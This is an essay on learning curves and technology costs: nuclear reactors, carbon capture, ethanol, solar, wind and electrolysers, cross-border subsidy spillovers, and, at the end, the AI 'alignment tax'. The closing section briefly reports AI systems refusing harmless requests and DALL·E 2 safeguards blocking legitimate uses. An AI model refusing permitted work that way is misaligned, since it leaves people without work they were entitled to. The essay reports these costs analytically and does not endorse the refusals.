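France built its nuclear plants under conditions that strongly favoured learning. From the early 1970s to 1999 it built 58 reactors, which supplied close to 80% of its electricity. One state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered them in standard series, starting with a proven American design, and managed construction itself. Public opposition had almost no effect. Between the sixth reactor and the 58th, the total number built doubled 3.3 times, which at a 20% learning rate would have cut the cost by about half.

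Instead the cost rose, as *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) showed. The estimates in the table are from *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler, 2012).

| Series | Reactors | Average construction time (months) | Cost (1998 francs per kilowatt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 63 | 4,900 |
| CP1 | 18 | 65 | 5,500 |
| CP2 | 10 | 67 | 6,500 |
| P4 | 8 | 78 | 6,900 |
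| P'4 | 12 | 90 | 8,400 |
| N4 | 4 | 126 | 11,000–13,300 |

Even without the N4 series, this works out at a learning rate of roughly −14%.

Grubler mainly blames design changes for the rising cost of French reactors. EDF wanted bigger reactors, French manufacturers wanted to replace American parts with their own, and the state nuclear research agency wanted technological leadership. The N4 was so different from earlier reactors that its builders could use little of what they had learned. France also had too much capacity by the early 1980s, so it stretched out construction to keep skilled teams together. Grubler thinks safety improvements contributed little, because they were never the main reason for the new designs.

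The programme still produced fairly cheap power. Operating costs stayed flat, and at a 5% discount rate the electricity cost about 0.2 francs per kWh, or 3 US cents in 1998. But the experience did not make France's next design, the EPR, cheap. The EPR at Flamanville took 17 years to build and cost about four times its original budget.

Grubler had no cost figures for individual reactors, so he used a model to divide the whole programme's yearly spending among the reactors under construction. In 2012 France's Court of Auditors published costs for pairs of reactors. In 2010 euros, it put the oldest plant, Fessenheim, at about €1,070 per kilowatt, the first N4 plant, Chooz, at about €2,060, and the second N4 plant, Civaux, at only €1,370. Grubler's model had estimated that one of Civaux's reactors was the most expensive in France.

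Escobar Rangel and Leveque (2015) used the auditors' figures in *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* and found a smaller rise in costs than earlier studies had. Larger reactors cost more, but costs fell as EDF repeated the same reactor type. They credit standardization with significant savings.

### South Korea as a counterexample

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (Ted Nordhaus, not the economist William Nordhaus) argued in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) that France and the United States had given a misleading picture of nuclear costs. They collected overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. Costs rose much less in most countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell continuously. The paper concluded that nuclear technology has no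 "inherent cost escalation trend".

*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear think tank where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, describes two unusual features of the Korean programme. South Korea began by importing large foreign reactors and skipped the demonstration stage, and a single company designs, builds, owns and operates all its plants.

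In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era. The Korean figures came from the utility, and no one had independently audited them. Costs had also fallen for early American reactors, but those were demonstration plants of up to a couple of hundred megawatts and the first commercial plants sold at a fixed price, so they are a poor guide to the costs of 1,000-megawatt reactors built after 1970. The reply also complained that the dataset was secret. The Breakthrough Institute now offers it for download, but publication doesn't make the Korean figures more reliable.

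Koomey and colleagues also criticised the French auditors' figures, which Lovering and colleagues had used. The auditors counted €73 billion but left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-opening costs. Including the €10 billion makes French reactors more expensive, but it makes the cost trend steeper only if most of that money was spent on the later reactors. Grubler, one of Koomey's colleagues on the paper, was also defending his own estimates.

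The objection that overnight costs leave out interest is stronger. At a 5% interest rate, with spending spread evenly over construction, interest adds about 14% to the cost of a plant that takes 63 months to build and 31% to one that takes 126 months. Overnight costs therefore understate the rise in cost when construction slows down.

The cost of building French nuclear reactors probably rose over the whole programme, though by less than Grubler first estimated, but probably fell within each series of reactors. If South Korea's figures are right, a country can avoid the overall rise by not changing its reactor design too often.

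### Why American reactors became more expensive

Tighter regulation after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the popular explanation for the rise in American reactor costs, is only part of the story. Costs and construction times did rise sharply for plants that were unfinished at the time. But 40% of American reactor cancellations came before the accident, according to Koomey and colleagues. And St. Lucie-2 in Florida, one of the last reactors to be completed, took only six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, so the rules didn't make every plant expensive.

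In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues broke down the cost of American nuclear reactors by component, much as Trancik's group had done for solar modules. Later plants of a standard design cost more than the first. Over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. On recent projects, workers' output per hour was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

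Nuclear power's cost problems come mostly from building something enormous outdoors, where a late delivery or a design change can leave thousands of people waiting. Two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, finished in 2023 and 2024 with $12 billion in federal loan guarantees, cost around $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $14 billion.

### Carbon capture and cellulosic ethanol

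A carbon capture unit removes carbon dioxide from a power station's exhaust for storage underground. Governments have promised billions for carbon capture, but few power stations have it. The Boundary Dam coal plant in Canada opened its unit in 2014 at a cost of about C$1.5 billion, including C$240 million from the federal government. Petra Nova in Texas followed in 2017 for about $1 billion. It sold its carbon dioxide to an oilfield, so it closed when the oil price collapsed in 2020. It reopened in 2023. The cost of the Kemper project in Mississippi rose from less than $3 billion to $7.5 billion before its owner gave up and burned natural gas instead. The US Department of Energy spent nearly $700 million on eight coal projects, of which only Petra Nova operated. Britain cancelled a £1 billion competition for capture projects in 2015.

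This is a poor record, but it can't tell us the learning rate, because developers hardly ever got to build a second plant.

In 2007, the US government mandated the use of cellulosic ethanol, a fuel made from stalks, straw and wood instead of grain. The law required 100 million gallons in 2010 and 16 billion in 2022. Producers could also get a tax credit of $1.01 per gallon, and several received federal grants or loan guarantees for their factories. Three large factories opened in 2014 and 2015, but all three had stopped production by 2020. Stalks arrived wet and full of dirt and jammed the machinery. Output in the 2010s never got much above 10 million gallons a year, so regulators cut the requirement every year, and fuel companies could also buy waivers.

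The ethanol mandate required fuel that nobody yet knew how to make reliably, whereas carmakers under a mandate could at least buy a working battery from the electronics industry. Everyone could see that the government would have to relax the ethanol mandate. As with carbon capture, there were too few factories to measure a learning rate.

### Concentrating solar power

Concentrating solar plants use mirrors to heat a fluid, which makes steam for a turbine. Many store the heat in molten salt so they can run after sunset. Spain paid about 27 cents per kWh for this power under its 2007 tariff and had built 2.3 GW by 2013, when subsidy cuts ended the boom. The United States gave large loan guarantees to several plants, including one in Nevada that failed after its salt tank leaked.

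Concentrating solar power did get cheaper. Dardour and colleagues put the average cost of its electricity at $412 per MWh in 2010 and $115 in 2025, a fall of 72%. World capacity grew from about 1.3 GW to 8.4 GW over the same period, or 2.7 doublings, which implies a learning rate of about 37%, compared with 23% for solar panels. The technology stayed expensive mainly because few people bought it, as solar panels were already cheaper.

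The 37% isn't very reliable, though, because so few plants open each year. From 2020 to 2023 the average stayed at $121 to $122, but each year's figure came from a single project. It fell to $106 in 2024 because the new plants were cheap Chinese ones, then rose by 9% in 2025. All nine plants that opened that year were in China, where developers now attach them to wind and solar farms as storage and give them fewer mirrors. This makes a plant cheaper per kilowatt but lowers its output. Construction costs in China fell by 48% per kilowatt between 2022 and 2025, but the average capacity factor of new plants also fell, from 36% to about 22%, so the cost per unit of expected yearly output fell by only about 15%.

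Operators of concentrating solar plants have learned a lot, however. Five older Chinese plants had capacity factors of 10% to 26% in their first full year and 28% to 34% in 2025. But solar panels with batteries now provide round-the-clock power more cheaply at good sites, so concentrating solar power has lost even the market for steady supply.

### Electrolysers, American rooftops and wind farms

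Electrolysers make hydrogen by using electricity to split water. The Inflation Reduction Act offered American producers of clean hydrogen a tax credit of up to $3 per kilogram. It is too early to call electrolysers a failure, but of the 520 GW of projects announced worldwide by 2024, only 20 GW had reached a final investment decision, according to *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026). The paper treats the learning rate as very uncertain, and tests values from 15% to 25% for the stack, the part that splits the water. There is even less evidence for the surrounding equipment and construction, which make up most of a project's cost.

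Rooftop solar has stayed expensive in the United States, even though buyers had a federal tax credit, usually 30%, for two decades and Americans have put panels on millions of homes. In 2012, German households paid only about half as much as American ones for a system, though both used much the same panels. The median American price was still around $4 per watt in 2023. Panels rarely made up more than a fifth of the price, and in some cheap systems they made up well under a tenth. Atouife and Jenkins report that soft costs, such as sales, permits and labour, remain far higher than in Germany or Australia. The total price did fall over time, so this is a case of slow learning in one part of the product.

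The contrast between components is even clearer in wind farms. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, while the balance of system (everything except the turbine) has not become cheaper on average in almost three decades. Suppose a $1,400 investment is split equally between the two. After 20 years at those rates, the turbine costs $310 and the rest still costs $700, so the total has fallen by 28%. Even if the turbine were free, the total would still be $700.

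Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of onshore wind power to fall towards a floor of about $35 per MWh. IRENA's world average for 2025 was already lower, at $33. That average is weighted by capacity, so it depends heavily on China, where turbines cost about a third as much as Western ones. The floor is therefore better read as a forecast for a typical country than as a physical limit.

### Unit size

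One gigawatt of solar capacity takes about two million 500-watt panels, which gives a factory's engineers many chances to try changes and correct mistakes. A reactor of the same capacity is a single unit that takes at least five years to build. In a 2020 article in *Science*, Charlie Wilson, Grubler and colleagues argued that small, "granular" technologies tend to learn faster, spread faster and put less money at risk in each attempt than large, "lumpy" ones.

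Reactors and carbon capture fit this theory well, but installation costs don't. American installers have fitted millions of small systems, yet installing one is still expensive. Wind companies have put up hundreds of thousands of turbines, and putting one up hasn't got cheaper. Concentrating solar plants come in large units but still got much cheaper, as did Korean reactors, according to official figures.

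### Linked parts

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) offers a mathematical reason why some products are harder to improve. In its model, an engineer picks a part at random and tries a new version. This also changes the cost of the parts linked to it, and the engineer keeps the new version only if the combined cost of all these parts falls.

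Suppose the cost of a part can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and currently stands at 0.1. If the part has no links, a random new version has a 10% chance of being cheaper. If it belongs to a group of three with a total cost of 0.3, all three costs change at once, and the chance that the new total is lower is 0.3³ ÷ 6, or about 0.45%. As costs fall, the gap between the two cases widens. In the long run, cost follows Wright's law with the exponent

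*a* = 1 ÷ (*γd*)

where *d* is the number of parts that each change affects, including the part itself, and *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single part. With *γ* = 1, the learning rate is 50% for unlinked parts, 21% if each change affects three parts and 7% if it affects ten. The total number of parts has no effect on the long-run rate.

If some parts of a product have more links to other parts, the part that improves most slowly eventually makes up most of the cost and determines how fast the whole product improves. Wind power seems to fit this pattern, since installation takes up a growing share of the total cost as turbines get cheaper.

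The model measures experience by the number of attempts to improve the product, and production is only a rough proxy for that number. McNerney and colleagues explain how to test their prediction using engineers' charts of which parts affect each other, but they didn't run the test, and *γ* is very hard to measure separately. The model also can't explain negative learning, since its engineer rejects every change that raises the cost. French engineers accepted such changes because they wanted reactors that were larger or more French in design. Grubler suggests that experience itself makes nuclear power more complex, as operators discover new problems and add equipment to deal with them. That would raise *d* over time, but it fits badly with the savings within each French series.

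### Local customization

Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt argued in 2020 that technologies stay expensive partly because they are complex and partly because they have to be adapted to each user and place. Solar modules are simple and the same everywhere, while nuclear plants and carbon capture units are complex and tailored to the site.

Customization explains the high cost of American rooftop solar better than unit size does, because each roof is different and thousands of local authorities set their own permit rules. But roofs also vary in Germany, where rooftop solar is cheaper. Much of the American customization comes from regulation and sales methods, which a government can change.

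Solar farms are another awkward case because they also need land, permits and local labour, yet their balance-of-system costs have fallen as quickly as module costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that this is because panels stayed about the same size and became easy to install, while turbines kept growing and became harder to put up. Cost declines may depend mainly on whether workers can repeat the same job, even in a different place each time.

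### Safety rules and input prices

Rules that change during construction are expensive because builders may have to tear out finished work. Such changes explain part of the rise in American nuclear costs, but Grubler thinks they explain little of the rise in France. Changing rules also affected coal plants. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) found that the cost of building American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. Pollution controls caused at least part of the rise. A coal plant that emits less sulphur is a better product, so some of the apparent negative learning is the cost of reducing pollution.

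The same study shows how an input can limit a technology's progress. Early coal plants turned less than 3% of the fuel's energy into electricity. The average had reached 32% to 34% by the 1960s and then stopped improving, so the price of coal became the main influence on fuel costs. That price fluctuates but has no long-run trend, because if traders could predict a fall, they would sell early and the price would drop at once. Coal power can't cost less than the coal it burns, however cheap the plant becomes, and adding carbon capture doesn't change that.

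Cellulosic ethanol is also vulnerable to input costs, because producers have to pay to collect and transport the stalks. Input prices explain almost none of the rise in construction costs for French reactors, whose operating costs stayed flat.

### The failures missing from the data

Most published learning rates come from technologies that succeeded, and this survivorship bias makes the typical learning rate look higher than it is. Suppose that half of 100 new technologies have a learning rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of zero. If researchers publish curves for 40 of the successes and 5 of the others, the published average is 17.8%, although the true average is 10%. With an error of that size, the learning investment required can be several times the estimate.

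Technologies that stay expensive can be missing from average learning rates even when researchers hide nothing. They sell badly, so their cumulative production hardly doubles and there is no learning curve to fit. Carbon capture on power plants is missing from the averages for this reason. Nuclear power is an exception because governments kept buying reactors while the cost rose.

Survivorship bias adds to the bias Nordhaus described, so a government has two reasons to plan with a learning rate below the published average.

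### What could have been checked in advance

| Case | Small units | Same job each time | Cost record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | Yes | Yes | Fell fast |
| Solar farm installation | Yes | Mostly | Fell fast |
| Wind turbines | Medium | Partly, as they kept growing | Fell slowly |
| Wind farm installation | Medium | No | Flat |
| American rooftop installation | Yes | No | Fell slowly, still high |
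| Concentrating solar power | No | No | Fell, on few plants |
| French reactors | No | Only within a series | Rose overall |
| Korean reactors | No | Mostly | Fell, unaudited |

The "same job" column matches the cost outcomes better than unit size does, with concentrating solar power as the clearest exception. The table omits carbon capture and cellulosic ethanol because they have no usable cost record, though both would score badly in both columns.

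Eight cases are very few, and it is easy to describe a job as "the same" once we know that it became cheaper. The cases also aren't independent tests of the theories, because the theories were partly built on them. Part of the answer also depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. For example, France looked like a model of standardization in 1974, and an analyst would have had to foresee that EDF would change the design.

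Electrolysers are a fairer test of whether repetition matters most in lowering costs, because their future costs are still unknown. If it does, factory-made stacks should get much cheaper over the next decade, while the plants around them will get cheaper to build only if developers settle on a standard design.

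## Who paid and who benefited across borders

When a technology becomes cheaper, much of the saving goes to people who paid little to bring the price down. German taxpayers are still paying for solar panels installed in 2010, while buyers in Pakistan and South Africa can now get better ones for about a twentieth of the 2010 price. A government that expects this has a reason to let another country pay first.

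### Spillovers between firms and countries

A learning spillover between firms occurs when one company's production lowers another company's costs. This happens when engineers change jobs, rivals take each other's products apart, or equipment makers build what they learned from one customer into the machines they sell to the next. Spillovers between countries work the same way, but also include the lower prices that foreign buyers pay.

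Memory chips provide some of the best-known evidence. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) studied seven generations of chips made between 1974 and 1992. It found an average learning rate of 20%, and a firm learned three times as much from a chip it made itself as from a chip made by a rival. Learning spilled over just as much between firms in different countries as between firms in the same country.

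A firm can learn mostly from its rivals, even if it learns three times as much from each chip it makes as from each chip they make, because together they make far more chips. If a firm makes 10 of every 100 chips, its own output counts for 10 × 3 = 30 and its rivals' output for 90, so three-quarters of its learning comes from other companies.

The knowledge of how to make solar panels cheaply is close to what economists call a global public good. Any number of countries can use it, and it is hard to keep them from doing so. Each country has reason to spend too little on such a good, because it pays the whole cost of its subsidy and gets only part of the benefit.

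### A two-country example

Suppose country A can spend $10 billion on solar subsidies, and the extra production would save the world's later buyers $18 billion. If A buys a third of those later panels, it would save $6 billion. The world would gain $8 billion, but A would lose $4 billion. Country B, which buys the rest, would save $12 billion without paying for any of the subsidies.

B would come out $2 billion ahead if it paid for the whole programme, but it does much better if A pays. If each waits for the other to pay, neither gets any of the $18 billion. They could also split the cost in proportion to their savings, which would leave A $2.7 billion better off and B $5.3 billion. Companies sometimes solve the same problem by pooling their work, as 14 American chipmakers did in 1987 when they formed the research consortium Sematech (Irwin and Klenow, 1996).

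A's decision depends on how much of the gain it keeps:

| Share of the gain that A keeps | A's net result | B's net result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$6.4 billion | +$14.4 billion |
| 33% | −$4.0 billion | +$12.0 billion |
| 56% | 0 | +$8.0 billion |
| 80% | +$4.4 billion | +$3.6 billion |

The world gains $8 billion in every row. Country A can keep a larger share if it has a large home market, if its own companies earn the profits, or if the learning doesn't spread to other countries.

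### Learning that travels and learning that stays

A factory can ship its modules almost anywhere, so a cheaper production line lowers prices worldwide. Improvements in installation stay more local. For example, a crew in Bavaria that learns to fit panels faster doesn't shorten the permit process in Texas.

For electrolysers, nobody yet knows which kind of learning will dominate, and the forecasts depend on it. Atouife and Jenkins compared several possibilities at the same learning rate. PEM electrolyser stacks use platinum and iridium. Alkaline stacks, an older type that the chlorine industry has used for decades, are built mainly from cheaper materials such as nickel. PEM starts with about 24 GW of experience if experience with both types counts, but only about 1 GW if alkaline experience is excluded.

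At a 20% learning rate, halving the price of Western PEM stacks from $600 to $300 per kilowatt takes about $60 billion of spending on stacks in the first case and $3 billion in the second. These figures are total purchases, not the extra cost above a rival. The second is smaller because both calculations start from the same price, and doubling 1 GW takes far fewer purchases than doubling 24 GW, so the difference doesn't show that isolation speeds up progress.

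For the rest of the plant, Atouife and Jenkins assumed a 10% learning rate and estimated how much construction it would take to bring American costs down to $1,000 per kilowatt. If learning is local, the United States has to build 54 GW and spend $64 billion. If it is global, the world has to build 189 GW and spend $224 billion, but the United States gets the lower cost however little of that it builds. In the deployment forecast they use for 2030, the United States builds about a tenth of the world's capacity, and a proportional share of the global spending would be around $23 billion.

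Local learning therefore strengthens the case for moving first. A country that builds early gets cheap plants that latecomers can't copy, which could help it export products made with hydrogen, such as ammonia and steel. But early spending in rich countries does much less for poor ones, which would have to pay for the same learning again. Governments have some influence over whether learning stays local. Using standard, ready-made plants helps knowledge spread to other countries, while export controls on factory equipment keep it within the country.

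### Do installation costs converge?

National differences in the cost of installing solar plants tend to shrink. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that about two-thirds of the gap between a country's balance-of-system cost and the world average disappears in 6.6 years. In their model, a country that now pays twice the average would pay about 44% more than average after four years and 15% more after ten.

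They suggest that learning spreads between countries, which they call a "plausible interpretation". That is plausible, but the same pattern appears in wind farms, where cost gaps between countries close even faster although the average cost has stayed flat. A country's costs can move towards the average without any learning, for example when a temporary shortage of workers ends. The model also assumes that every country's costs are moving towards the same average, so it isn't designed to identify a country whose permit rules will keep its costs high.

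Studies of Californian installers measure learning more directly, but their findings conflict. Bollinger and Gillingham's *Learning-by-Doing in Solar Photovoltaic Installations* (2013) used data on every installation in the state from 2002 to 2012. It found that learning by doing lowered non-hardware costs by only about 12 cents per watt, and that little of the learning spilled over to other firms. It concluded that economic efficiency alone could hardly justify California's subsidies, although the gains to buyers and the environment exceeded the programme's cost.

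In an earlier, more favourable study, *Learning-by-Doing and the Optimal Solar Policy in California*, Van Benthem, Gillingham and Sweeney (2008) calculated that the best subsidy would be about as large as the one California adopted. But they assumed that learning by doing existed, whereas Gillingham later measured it with Bollinger.

In *A Policy by Any Other Name*, Bradt (2024) found much larger effects in California between 2008 and 2013. Learning saved $1.12 per watt, and firms learned 82% as much from a rival's installation as from one of their own. The periods overlap, so most of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. Bradt modelled firms entering and leaving the market and allowed for lasting differences in their productivity. But he found that a 1% increase in a firm's experience cut its installation costs by 0.7% to 0.9%, which implies a learning rate of 38% to 46%. That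 is around or above the top of the usual range for any technology, so the estimate may be too high.

Even on Bradt's figures, spillovers were stronger within a local market than between markets. Californian subsidies may have helped other Californian installers a great deal, but that is weak evidence that they made installation cheaper in other countries.

### Where the benefits of German subsidies went

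The evidence of international spillovers is stronger for panels. In *Demanding Innovation*, Gerarden (2022) modelled competition between 15 manufacturers that made about 70% of the world's conventional panels from 2010 to 2015. He measured innovation by the share of sunlight that a firm's panels turned into electricity. Buyers can check this measure, and it doesn't depend on how patent offices work. Firms in the model invest in better panels when they expect to sell more of them, so a subsidy in one country can lead to innovation that benefits buyers everywhere.

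German subsidies led manufacturers to innovate more, and the resulting lower costs led people to buy more panels. Gerarden estimates that 86% of those extra panels went to buyers outside Germany. At first most went to buyers in Germany, but the share going abroad grew as other markets grew.

The 86% describes where the benefit went, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. Without any country's subsidies, solar adoption over the six years would have been 51% lower if costs had still fallen as they did, and 78% lower if innovation had also slowed. The 78% estimate depends on the assumption that subsidies had the same proportional effect on all other cost savings as on those from better efficiency, which explained only 3% to 32% of the fall in production costs. Gerarden calls this assumption "somewhat speculative". Innovation adds 4% to the economic benefits of the subsidies if only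 efficiency gains are counted, and more than doubles them under the broader assumption.

### The price of splitting supply chains

Helveston, He and Davidson (2022), in *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains*, fitted experience curves to module prices in China, Germany and the United States, adjusting for the price of silicon. They then simulated what would have happened if, beginning in 2006 or 2007, each country had gradually shifted to learning only from its own installations.

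| | Module price in 2020 (per kW) | Price with national supply chains | Savings from global supply chains, 2008–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $250 | $387 | $36 billion |
| Germany | $357 | $652 | $7 billion |
| United States | $424 | $877 | $24 billion |

Germany's early subsidies did much to create the market, but it saved the least of the three countries because it had bought many of its panels before they became cheap.

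Two of the assumptions behind the $67 billion total raise it, and a third lowers it. Helveston and colleagues held installations constant, although people would have bought fewer panels at twice the price. They also attributed the whole experience curve to production. If production explains only half of the exponent, as in the American wartime data, the premium for American buyers falls from 107% to about 44%. The total is lowered because the model leaves out the extra expense any country would have faced in moving an entire supply chain home.

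Splitting the supply chain now would raise prices less, because each of these countries already has a lot of experience. Under the same method, a gradual split beginning in 2020 would make modules 20% to 25% more expensive in 2030 than they would be without a split.

### Why Germany paid anyway

Making solar power cheap for other countries was at most one of Germany's motives. A commentary published by Project Syndicate around 2012 praised Germany for "picking up the bill for everybody else", but also described its policy as sound industrial strategy and a way of meeting European climate targets. It predicted that Germany would end up with a strong cluster of solar companies.

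In the two-country example, country A pays willingly if it expects to keep more than 56% of the gain. Around 2007 Germany had some reason to expect a large share, though this forecast proved wrong. Germany was the biggest solar market, Q-Cells was becoming the world's largest cell maker, and German engineering firms sold equipment to factories abroad.

The law's supporters in Germany also had domestic reasons to back it. Farmers, roof owners and installers earned money from the tariff whether or not the world price fell. For many Greens and Social Democrats, renewable power was part of the case against nuclear power, which had been deeply unpopular since the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The coalition that passed the tariff law in 2000 also agreed with the utilities that year to close Germany's reactors. Solar was far too small to replace them at the time, but it made an alternative easier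 to believe in.

The tariff had no fixed budget, so nobody told voters anything close to what it would eventually cost. In 2004 the environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, said that supporting renewables would cost an average household about €1 a month, the price of a scoop of ice cream. By 2017 the cost was about €20 a month. If he had given that figure in 2004, the tariff might well have been smaller, and other countries might have benefited less.

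### A "gift to the world"?

China's cities backed solar for jobs and exports, and Germany backed it to build an industry. Gregory Nemet has called cheap solar panels China's "gift to the world", as Helveston and colleagues recount, and people have said much the same about Germany, but neither country acted out of generosity.

Germany lost much of that industry. It had more than 100,000 solar jobs in 2011 and fewer than half as many in 2015. Chinese competition explains only part of the loss, because most solar jobs are in installation and sales, and Germany's own market shrank by three-quarters between 2012 and 2014.

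Some rival technologies may also have suffered. ITIF's *The Impact of China’s Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) argues that subsidised Chinese panels became so cheap that promising alternatives couldn't compete. A preliminary study of company patents by Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025), in *The Power of Industrial Policy*, also found that Chinese competition had a negative effect. Something similar happened earlier in optical electronics, where manufacturers moved production to East Asia and the established design became so cheap that firms largely abandoned newer ones. But Helveston and colleagues point out that many maturing industries settle on one design and a few large producers without government help. Buyers have gained from cheap silicon panels, but it is uncertain whether a better alternative was lost.

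Poorer countries gained the most relative to what they had paid. Pakistan, which had spent almost nothing on developing the technology, imported about 17 GW of panels in 2024, largely for households and businesses that wanted an alternative to expensive and unreliable grid power.

But cheap hardware doesn't make power equally cheap for everyone. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that differences in the cost of capital explained about a quarter of the variation in solar costs between countries in 2022, as much as differences in the cost of building the plants. Lenders in Islamabad still charge far more than lenders in Berlin, and German subsidies didn't reduce that difference.

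### Tariffs and local-content rules

A country that no longer wants to pay for foreign factories can tax imports or subsidise only local products. Both policies aim to keep more of the gain at home, but import tariffs on panels have been a poor way to do this.

*Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs* (Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues, 2026) studied four rounds of American tariffs between 2012 and 2018. Chinese manufacturers responded by making more panels elsewhere, mostly in South-East Asia, and the share they made outside China rose from 5% to 20% by 2019. American manufacturers gained a little and the government collected some revenue, but buyers and the environment lost more. The tariffs also destroyed more jobs in installation than they created in factories. They moved production from China to slightly more expensive countries and left American manufacturers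 with less than a quarter of the domestic market.

Gerarden and colleagues looked for cost savings from a larger national industry and found no convincing evidence of any. This counts against the usual defence of such tariffs, which is that a protected industry will learn and eventually compete.

Local-content rules can make more sense for the country that imposes them. Stanford SCCEI reports that China kept 93% of the gains from its electric car subsidies, because its buyers imported few cars and its carmakers used Chinese batteries. American and European subsidies also benefited companies and consumers in Japan and South Korea. But EPIC's *Hyuk-soo Kwon, University of Chicago* (2024), a summary of an earlier version of the same research, notes that China's list of approved suppliers limited the benefits to other countries.

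Suppose a local-content rule lets country A keep two-thirds of the gain from its $10 billion subsidy instead of one-third, but lowers the total gain from $18 billion to $16 billion. A now comes out $0.7 billion ahead instead of losing $4 billion, while B's gain falls from $12 billion to $5.3 billion. The rule is worse for the world than an open subsidy, but better than no subsidy, and A would choose not to subsidize without it.

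The argument is weaker if A would have paid anyway, or if an open subsidy attracts some factories to A by itself. Head and colleagues estimate that buyer subsidies without a local-content rule would raise the number of electric car factories in North America by about 16% and the number of cell factories by 7%. Gerarden and colleagues found that, in the American solar market, a subsidy for domestic panel manufacturing would be better than tariffs or no policy. They also found that spending the same amount on panels from any country would be better still, both for the United States and for the rest of the world.

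## The alignment tax and how it is measured

The alignment tax, also called the safety tax, is the money, time and performance a company gives up to make its AI system aligned, meaning that the system reliably does what the people responsible for it intend. The company bears the whole tax, while much of the benefit of a safer system goes to people who never buy anything from the company. A country that subsidizes solar panels for the rest of the world is in a similar position.

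LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to release an unaligned system. If the tax is at its maximum, aligning a system destroys all of its performance.

### Where the idea came from

*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea of an alignment tax to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and says the researcher Paul Christiano popularized the term. EA Forum's *alignment tax* cites a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky and a 2020 talk by Christiano. Yudkowsky was mostly worried about delay. He argued that a careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less, than a rival that cut every corner. His evidence was analogies with space probes and secure software, which take much longer to build than careless versions would.

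The EA Forum summarizes Christiano's distinction between two responses to the alignment tax. One is to get companies to pay it, by persuading them or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, either by speeding up work on kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. A policy that made safe techniques cheap, as subsidies may have done for solar panels, would be an example of the second.

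### The parts of the tax

Safety training can make a model worse at its job, and checking its requests and answers takes extra computing. A cautious system also refuses some harmless requests. Testing delays the release, and the company has to pay staff for all this work. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's alignment team, grouped these burdens into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Kokotajlo (2020) had already divided competitiveness in a similar way, into performance, cost and date, in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. Date deserves its own category because a safe system could match its rivals on performance and cost and still arrive too late to matter.

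Leike also suggested a way to turn lost capability into money. If an aligned model performs worse, its owner can often make up the difference by having it produce several answers and choosing the best. The tax is the extra computing this takes. If the model needs *n* attempts instead of one on a share *f* of its tasks, then

tax = *f* × (*n* − 1)

Two attempts at every task is a tax of 100%, and four attempts at a tenth of tasks is 30%. (Leike's essay gives 40% for the second case, which counts the first attempt as extra.)

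Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be too high in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 had cautious safeguards that blocked some legitimate uses, and rivals with fewer safeguards spread more widely. But the products also differed in other ways, as he acknowledged.

### Early measurements, 2021 and 2022

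In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested one of the simplest alignment methods, which is to show a language model examples of good behaviour before each request. The examples were invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two coding tests, they made small models much worse but improved the two largest, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). On Lambada, a language test, the examples slightly lowered the scores of models of every size, although changing the test's format had a much larger effect. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger methods could still carry a large alignment tax.

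OpenAI tried a stronger method the next year, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It hired 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's answers. It trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained the main model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. The resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than the original GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original kind of training removed most of these losses without making the contractors like the answers less.

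The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took about nine months. Once OpenAI could reuse the data and code, it needed only about three months to produce a fairly good model.

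### Negative taxes and windfalls

If safety training makes a product better, its alignment tax is negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* presents human-feedback training as the clearest example, since all the leading companies, including some that seemed to care little about safety, adopted it to stay competitive. It also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper in which this training improved large models but worsened the performance of those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

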